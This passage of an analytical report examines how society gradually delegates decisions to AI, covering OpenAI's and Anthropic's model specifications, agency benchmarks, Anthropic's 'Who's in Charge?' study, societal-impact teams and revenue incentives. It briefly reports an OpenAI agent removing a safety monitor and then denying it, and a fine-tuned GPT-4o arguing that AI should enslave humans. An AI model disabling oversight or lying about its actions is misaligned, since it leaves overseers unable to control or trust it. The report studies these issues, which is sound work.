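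Claimants have good reason to welcome the change, since 3,250 fewer of them get a wrong decision each year. The office might have chosen to automate half its work if asked, but nobody asked. It made ten separate decisions, each about five per cent of its claims, while the developer's ten decisions were each about a model. The example assumes that the office never reverses any of this automation, though a real office might after a bad enough mistake.

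Competition between developers makes the total even harder to see. Suppose five developers release two of the ten models each, and the office keeps all five as suppliers. Each developer sees its own models decide 10 per cent of the claims, so an internal alarm set at 20 per cent would not go off at any of them. A developer's figure can even fall while the total rises. If the office drops one supplier and a rival's model takes over its 10 per cent of the claims plus another 5 per cent, the dropped developer sees only that it has lost a customer.

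Rival developers have little reason to show each other their customers' traffic. When a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may receive no records. The benefits office can work out its own total if it thinks to, but it cannot work out the totals for the banks, courts and employers that its claimants also deal with.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

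The best evidence that developers do address delegation is in their model specifications. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

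日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how GPT, as OpenAI's revised Model Spec now calls the model, should respond when a user asks for help that conflicts with a skill they want to learn. GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It should also encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for human relationships.

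In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if GPT either places the order right away or flatly refuses. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's reasoning for this at length. OpenAI argues that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants, or what a future society should choose. GPT may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz likes much of the document but complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake order arguably has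 this fault. A harder case would be a user who lets GPT choose every meal for a year and is delighted with the results.

OpenAI also added a rule that nobody can override in a conversation. GPT must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and it must not undermine human control over future models. The rule protects a manager's power to overrule an agent, but the furniture maker's managers never lost that power.

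The Model Spec also contains OpenAI's own commitments, called red-line principles. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) committed to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. It also promised not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged. They come close to describing gradual disempowerment, but they most naturally apply to customers who intend harm, rather than to a council that automates its planning decisions to save money.

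OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what was good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious argument, and it should appeal to critics of corporate power. Under this policy, however, GPT will not refuse to decide the next five per cent of benefit claims on the grounds that society has already delegated enough decisions.

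### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Under the January 2026 version, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should simply help. But if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

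Anthropic argues that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and avoid encouraging unhealthy dependence on AI. This kind of reasoning about society as a whole is largely missing from Anthropic's capability thresholds.

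In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic itself is asking. People who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of those people, so Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". In the most extreme cases, Claude must refuse whatever the argument for helping.

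Kulveit and co-authors start from much the same premise, that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. But Anthropic's remedy assumes that people will no longer be needed and puts a model in their place. A ministry whose clerks might once have refused an unlawful order would now depend on Claude to refuse it, and on Anthropic to have trained Claude properly. The instruction also helps little when power shifts lawfully without anyone trying to grab it, as at the benefits office.

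Anthropic writes that giving AI systems high-stakes power that people cannot take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. It can apply this policy to its own systems, but it has much less influence over a government that hands over the same power five per cent at a time.

### How the texts enter training

A specification has no effect on a model until staff turn it into training material. Typically, they collect or generate prompts to which a principle applies, have the model write several answers to each, and have people or another model score the answers against the specification. Training then makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce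 training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models' behavior can fall short of the text. Training may lag behind the latest version or accidentally teach the opposite of what the document asks, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new circumstances. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but does not fully solve it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

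Training can also change behavior that developers did not mean to change. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

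That experiment concerned a bad trait, so a developer cannot infer from it how far respect for human agency would spread. Still, given that result and OpenAI's experience, it would be unwise to assume that a lesson will stay within the situations staff train on or that it will carry over to all others. Long automated jobs are the hard case for delegation. A model may learn from thousands of practice chats to ask students whether they want to solve a problem themselves, but someone would have to test whether it would also interrupt a batch of benefit claims to tell a manager that nobody has checked its refusals since spring. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach models the values themselves and plans to share the results later.

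### Testing for respect and reliance

Benjamin Sturgeon and co-authors built the most direct test of these traits, HumanAgencyBench, in 2025. They used AI models to write requests from imaginary users, to filter out unsuitable ones and to grade the answers. The benchmark has six parts, which measure whether an assistant:

- asks clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous;
- avoids manipulating the user's values;
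- corrects misinformation;
- leaves important decisions to the user;
- encourages learning;
- maintains social boundaries, for instance by not posing as a friend.

The models of the time gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently score higher, which suggests that developers cannot expect support for agency to improve just because models become more capable. The scores are now more than a year old and should not be used to judge today's models. Testing newer models would still not show how people's habits change, because the users in the test are imaginary. The test can show whether a model leaves an important decision to the user, but not whether a real person would keep bringing it more decisions.

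In March 2026, OpenAI released its own broader test, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of scenarios to check as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI found that its newer models complied better than older ones. It believes most of the improvement is genuine and attributes a small part to judging the older models by rules written after they were trained.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for future releases, alongside mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. It was looking for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Automated graders judged that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97 per cent of the time in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version.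 OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, or about 1.2 million people based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

This is good evidence that a developer can turn a social worry into a release test within months. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations and built the graders, and a better answer does not prove that the user became less dependent. The test is also about attachment, so it could miss the young people in Altman's example, who do whatever ChatGPT advises, if they had plenty of friends and saw the chatbot only as an excellent adviser.

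### When there is no user to advise

All these tests and most of the rules behind them concern how a model helps someone. In the benefits office, an automated process sends the model a claim and receives a decision, and no caseworker is present to whom the model could offer a choice. The decision affects the claimant, but the instructions come from the office, which wants the claim decided.

OpenAI has rules for such work. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, describes an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks for confirmation when a supplier's bank details have changed. This is sensible protection against fraud. A person checks the suspicious bill, and the firm can stop checking the rest, which is a large part of the agent's appeal.

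The firm can often change the rules as well. Constantin reports that most of them are defaults, which can be altered by users and by businesses that build services on OpenAI's models. OpenAI introduced the new guidance on supporting human agency as a set of defaults. A tutoring company may want its model to encourage learning, but a company that sells automated claims handling has little use for a model that offers to work through claims with office staff.

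Training could have more effect earlier, when a manager asks a model to help plan the automation. A model that follows OpenAI's reasoning might mention that the office will lose the people who could check its decisions, and suggest that some caseworkers keep deciding a sample of claims by hand. That advice would be useful, and some managers would take it, but a manager with a shrinking budget may automate the work anyway. OpenAI's principles require the model to respect that choice.

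### Whether better conversations add up

Developers can fairly reply that society's delegation is made up of individual choices, so millions of slightly better conversations should add up too. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It examines the use of AI models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, this use increased between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers found a similar trend in 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their histories.

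The donors were often unaware of how much they used AI in this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. Some of their reliance therefore seems to fail Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection. Cheng and colleagues identify two causes, people's perceptions of AI and the models' behaviour, and they propose that models give answers that help users deliberate for themselves. The sample of 52 volunteers is small, and the public prompts may not be typical, but the findings give developers a reason to think that training can address part of the problem.

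The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people ask an assistant to make 100 million personal decisions a week and accept every answer. If better training leads people to make one in fifty of those decisions themselves, they take back two million decisions a week. A law or public campaign would probably cost more to achieve the same result.

But better training may also lead people to bring the assistant more of their decisions. If the number of requests rises by five per cent, to 105 million, and one user in fifty still decides alone, the assistant makes 102.9 million decisions a week. The total has risen even though every conversation is better for the user's independence. To find out which effect is larger, a developer would have to follow real users for months. Developers have begun to study their users' conversations in bulk. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns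 in real-world AI usage* (2026), for example, analyzes 1.5 million Claude conversations. But this work is not part of the tests that a model must pass before release.

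## What developers' societal-impact teams study and what they can decide

Developers' studies of their users often come from societal-impact teams, which study how AI models affect people, work and institutions. Their work overlaps with societal delegation far more than safety testing does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ or have tried to hire such researchers, but none appears to have given them the power to delay a release.

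### Anthropic's researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic brought three research groups together in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. At the launch, Anthropic said that Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy, and the Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Institute had about 30 staff. That includes the red team, which works largely on threats such as hacking, so the number studying society was smaller.

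Three months earlier, Societal Impacts had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, saw his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reason to keep quiet about, and sharing them with Anthropic's leaders and the public. The Verge's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* found no direct counterpart to the team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

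Anthropic's societal-impacts team has a broad remit. On its page, *Societal Impacts*, it commits to measuring how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and to using the findings to improve models and products. It has asked nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI. It has also analysed millions of interactions with AI agents to measure how much freedom people give them and how that changes with experience. This analysis is one of the most direct measurements of delegation any developer has made.

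The Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, touches on gradual disempowerment in several places. Researchers want to know what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, and how to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI. They also ask how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work that used to train them. The furniture maker has this problem once its buyer retires. But the agenda has no question about how much authority an organisation has handed to AI in total, or what taking it back would require.

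The boldest question is whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. Such a control could slow delegation directly. Anthropic does not claim to have one, and asks whether the public would clearly benefit if it did. In September, Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). Anthropic reasons similarly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, warning that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

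### The economists

Anthropic's *Economics* assigns the company's economists to study how AI affects individuals, firms and economies, and to help policymakers and the public prepare. In July, the company also committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. The first priority in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) is AI's impact on workers inside firms and workplaces, where much delegation takes place.

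Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants the team to influence the company's own choices too. At a Harvard forum in September, he said his staff were exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them, though he did not know whether this was possible. He also wanted to help the company understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its decisions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

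Jason Furman, the economist who moderated the forum, showed how hard that steering would be when he asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as helping a worker or displacing one. McCrory answered that it would do both, since Furman would gain and the assistant would lose. The distinction between helping and displacing workers is even less useful for delegation, because a model that helps a minister decide faster displaces nobody but may leave the minister deciding very little.

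A law student then asked McCrory about a US missile strike in February that killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Iran. Members of Congress had asked the Pentagon whether AI, including a Palantir system that reportedly incorporated Claude, helped pick the target. Bloomberg had reported, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, that some staff had trusted the system's AI too much. According to The Harvard Crimson, McCrory answered that he did not know the specifics, which an economist could hardly be expected to know. If over-reliance on AI did contribute to the strike, it was over-reliance by an institution, which a team that studies jobs or consumer chats would probably not have noticed.

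### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its economic research team. The company says it hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The team's work includes *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist, and his co-authors. *Who's in Charge?* cites it as evidence that people rely on AI assistants for help with decisions at work. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size or given the team any role in release decisions.

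Google DeepMind has said less about its plans. In 2025 it advertised for a research scientist to study what comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the effect on the foundations of human society. In January 2026 Shane Legg, one of its founders, announced he was looking for an economist to lead a small team on post-AGI economics and report directly to him. Reporting to a founder could give the work influence. However, researchers interested in the world after AGI may overlook the earlier years in which councils and furniture makers hand over their decisions.

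| Unit | What it studies | Size | Who leads it | Publishing and advice | Power to delay or block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal Impacts, Anthropic | How AI affects people's thinking, work and relationships | 9 in December 2025 | Deep Ganguli, within the Institute | Publishes; feeds findings into Claude's behaviour, tests and products | None announced |
| Economics, Anthropic | Effects on individuals, firms and economies | Not published | Peter McCrory, within the Institute | Publishes and funds research; advises on public costs of company decisions | None announced |
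| Anthropic Institute as a whole | The above, plus security threats and AI-driven research | About 30 at launch | Jack Clark, co-founder | Publishes; advises the company and its trustees | None announced |
| Economic research, OpenAI | AI's uses, benefits and effects on society | Not published | A chief economist | Publishes; formal advisory role not published | None announced |
| Research on society after AGI, Google DeepMind | Economy and society once AGI exists | A "small team" planned | An economist reporting to Shane Legg, as planned | Not published | None announced |

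### Advice without a veto

A team can influence decisions without the power to veto them. Anthropic promises that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and describes two ways this could happen, with an example of each. The company could share data it would otherwise have kept to itself, as with its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. It could also change how it releases technology, as when analyses of hacking threats informed Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative.

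The research on hacking, a danger developers already consider when deciding on releases, affected a release, while the economic research affected what the company told the public. The Institute has not yet given an example of Anthropic changing how it released a model because customers were handing over too many decisions to AI.

The Institute also expects to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board and are meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees helped develop the research agenda. They are an unusually powerful audience for social research, but helping to choose a board is a slow way to affect any one product.

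Societal research has a weaker place in Anthropic's daily work. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and to grade its progress in public, but it doesn't require goals for societal impact. Staff at Societal Impacts have also struggled to get their findings to change products, according to a summary of a Verge podcast, Decoder's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025). Anthropic may have recognized this problem. Zoë Hitzig, one of the Institute's first hires, had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and her new job was to connect the economists' work to the training of models.

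Anthropic also judges itself against a wider set of aims, the five "pillars" of its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The first is powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms, and a permanent loss of human influence would fit that description. The third is for democracies to lead in AI and use it to serve the public better. By the third pillar's standard, the imaginary benefits office made progress with every release, because claimants got fewer wrong decisions. To track delegation, a company would need a measure that could get worse while the service improved.

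McCrory gave a principled reason for keeping such teams advisory, saying their research should help society make choices that Anthropic "shouldn't be the ones to unilaterally make". Most people would probably agree that a company's economists should not decide how many caseworkers a country keeps. The argument is weaker when the choice is Anthropic's own, such as whether to sell a product that approves claims with nobody checking them.

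### What *Who's in Charge?* measured

*Who's in Charge?*, which appeared in January 2026, is the study that comes closest to connecting real conversations with gradual disempowerment. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas, of the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, and David Duvenaud, also of Toronto. Douglas and Duvenaud had helped Kulveit write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. Anthropic's website lists the study under its Alignment team rather than Societal Impacts, so interest in the subject extends beyond the teams assigned to study society.

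The researchers needed something they could detect in a chat, so they defined disempowerment within a particular situation. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they feel otherwise. Or they might understand the facts and their own values, but send the council a letter written by an assistant that misstates their position.

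A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation would have one of these effects. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, when the assistant could give a user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential, when a user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
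- Action distortion potential, when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to someone they are in love with.

They applied these definitions to 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out chats with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work, and those with malicious users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level. The screening kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the published rates are probably a little low.

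Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the work puts value judgement distortion at about one in 2,100 and action distortion at one in 6,000. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

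The order changes when moderate cases are included. The researchers analysed patterns in 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. A moderate rating for action means roughly that a user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, while a severe one means that the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Action distortion potential, the kind closest to delegation, therefore seems to be the most common of the three, mostly in a form that few users would find alarming.

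The rate varied widely with the subject of the conversation. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the figure was below 1 per cent. In some of the worst cases, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude wrote the messages, chose the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Users generally sent the messages with little or no change.

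The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations, such as a user coming back to say that a message they had sent "wasn't me". They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent, including cases where people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. They found none for value judgements. These figures are probably minimums, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it.

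### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Personal subjects also became more common, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so the change in subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

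The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model would more likely cause a sudden jump. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. For example, as models stopped making basic mistakes, fewer people would have had technical failures to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up more of the ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that society as a whole was becoming more dependent.

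For all three kinds of potential, users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than the average for all rated conversations. Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, which suggests that they had not noticed the beliefs were false. Ratings fell well below average only when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own. Those signs often included regret.

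Ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers roughly as people would. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Standard training thus did not seem to make the problem worse on these prompts, but it did not reduce it either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary use.

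### Why the study stops at the individual

The researchers wrote that they wanted to measure every form of human disempowerment, but that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They used a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, in which models read conversations and staff see only summaries of groups of them. This protects users well, but if someone asks Claude on Monday whether to leave their job, on Wednesday how to resign and on Friday what to do next, the analysis treats the three conversations as if they came from different people.

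Delegation by an institution is even harder to detect. If the furniture maker changes suppliers, the decision might involve a manager's chat with an AI system, an overnight job by the purchasing agent and a meeting where no AI was used. Researchers reading one transcript at a time cannot tell who made the decision. *Who's in Charge?* also covered only the consumer service, Claude.ai, so it excluded the firm's agents, which connect directly to a developer's models, as many businesses' systems do.

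Privacy is only part of the explanation, because the definition of disempowerment would also leave out much of societal delegation. Losing a skill does not count if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values without it. The paper's example is a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS. Deference does not count by itself either. A buyer who happily lets an agent choose the timber, and would endorse the arrangement on reflection, is not disempowered, even if the firm could no longer manage without the agent. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the scenario Kulveit and co-authors describe could happen with or without much of this individual disempowerment.

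Developers could collect some of the missing evidence. The researchers call for interviews, studies that follow users across many sessions, randomised trials, and work on structural forms of disempowerment, in which AI narrows what people can do. Users can consent to most of this research, so it need not weaken anyone's privacy. To study institutions, a developer would need its customers' agreement, and a bank may not want its AI supplier to publish how few loans its staff still review.

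### What developers publish about safety

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and co-authors examined how much of the companies' published research deals with AI after release. They selected the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from a set of 9,439 generative AI papers dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They then compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

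They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They saw large gaps in research on health care, finance and misinformation, and on persuasive or addictive features. Delegation depends on how people use models in such settings. However, their count of papers could not include research that companies keep private, and it ended before most of the work described above.

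A newer but cruder count gives a different picture for Anthropic. By November 2026, its research pages listed 51 posts by the Alignment team, 38 by the Frontier Red Team, 35 on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), 26 by Economics and 25 by Societal Impacts. The two social teams together had as many posts as the Alignment team. These figures are only a rough guide to effort, because posts vary from long studies to short notes and *Who's in Charge?* counts under Alignment. But a lack of publications no longer looks like Anthropic's main weakness on this subject.

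Strauss and co-authors recommended giving outside researchers more access to data on how people use AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tried this with three research institutions, which designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage through Anthropic Insights. The agreements let the company review the work for accuracy, user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, and confidential information. Anthropic's account of the pilot says the researchers could otherwise publish findings even if they were "inconvenient for Anthropic". The exception for confidential information could matter a great deal for delegation, because it is commercially sensitive which customers have automated which decisions.

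### Closures and departures

Until October 2024, OpenAI had a team called AGI Readiness, whose remit was close to this risk. It advised the company on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for very powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would disband the team and move its staff to other teams. The group's economists became a separate team under the new chief economist. Brundage's reasons for leaving included wanting more independence and more freedom to publish. Fortune noted that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the preceding months, and interpreted these departures and the team's closure as signs that the company's priorities were shifting.

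Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to the departure of at least two economists. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, who left in September 2025. According to WIRED, his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. He later joined METR, the evaluation nonprofit, according to Gizmodo.

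Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it had to take responsibility for outcomes. He has a point, since a paper on job losses does not help anyone find work. But a company can do both, and outsiders who have seen the research are often the best judges of its solutions. The sources' account shows that some OpenAI researchers no longer felt free to report bad news. It does not prove that the company suppressed any particular finding, since the sources were anonymous and may have had grievances.

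OpenAI created the shorter-lived Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, says the team explained that mission to staff and the public and helped keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with it. In early 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work in other groups, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

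The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, a job studying how the world would change in response to AI. The new role was nominally closer to society's delegation of decisions to AI than his old one, but he left in July. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told colleagues no single incident had prompted him to leave and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major developers. OpenAI had not named a successor when his departure was reported. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year.

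Each of these changes has an ordinary explanation, and people in a fast-growing industry change jobs often. None of the teams is known to have had a veto over releases, so closing them removed no formal check on delegation. But the changes disrupted the continuity needed to study a slow trend. Someone has to ask the same questions every year, and between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI repeatedly moved or lost the people whose job was to ask them.

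Sharma, the lead author of *Who's in Charge?*, had led research on safeguards at Anthropic. He resigned in February 2026, within two weeks of the company publishing the study. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic said it was grateful for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety. He did not accuse the company in the letter of interfering with the study, and Anthropic had published findings that were unflattering to its own product. Sharma and his co-authors released their prompts and rating scales, so other developers can run the same measurements on their own users.

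## How delegation earns developers money

A safety team that tried to slow delegation would be asking its company to sell less. Developers charge businesses mainly for how much work their models do, and every decision that moves from a person to a model adds to that work. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

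### From a decision to a bill

Customers pay for AI models in two main ways. Some pay a flat monthly subscription to use an assistant up to certain limits. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay for each token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) that the model reads or writes.

Agents use a lot of tokens. When the furniture maker's buyer asked a chatbot to compare two quotes for oak, the model read the quotes and wrote a paragraph. An agent that does the buyer's whole job reads the suppliers' emails, checks stock, drafts an order and starts again when a delivery is late. The firm pays for the text at every step, including text that no person reads. Anthropic says its agent products need more computing power than its other products, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

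Developers profit less directly from delegation by subscribers. If a subscriber hands over more work but stays within the plan's limits, the developer's costs rise and its income does not. The developer gains only if the subscriber reaches the limit and moves to a more expensive plan. But subscriptions are the smaller part of Anthropic's business. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80 per cent, came from businesses that pay by use.

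For these customers, the time people need to check AI work limits how much of it they can buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent uses 50 cents' worth of tokens on each order and the buyer needs six minutes to check one. She can check 80 orders in an eight-hour day, so the developer earns at most $40 a day. If she checks only one order in ten, the agent can handle 800 orders a day and the developer can earn up to $400. The firm could also buy a second agent to check the first, and the developer would then earn money from the review too.

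A furniture maker doesn't need 800 orders a day, though. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that companies may respond to cheaper software by building more of it, while an insurer that processes claims faster may just have less work left. The imaginary benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year, however cheaply a model decides them. Once AI decides them all, a developer can earn much more from that office only if its AI takes over another kind of decision, such as which claimants to investigate for fraud. Growth outside programming may therefore depend on customers delegating more kinds of decisions, which matters more for human influence than delegating more decisions of the same kind.

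Falling prices add to the pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Claude Opus 5. If the whole saving came out of Anthropic's income, customers would have to delegate two-thirds more tasks for that income to stay the same.

### What customers spend

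Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the three months to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The company put its run rate at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. It calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can push the figure up quickly. Multiplying the September quarter's revenue by four gives about $68 billion.

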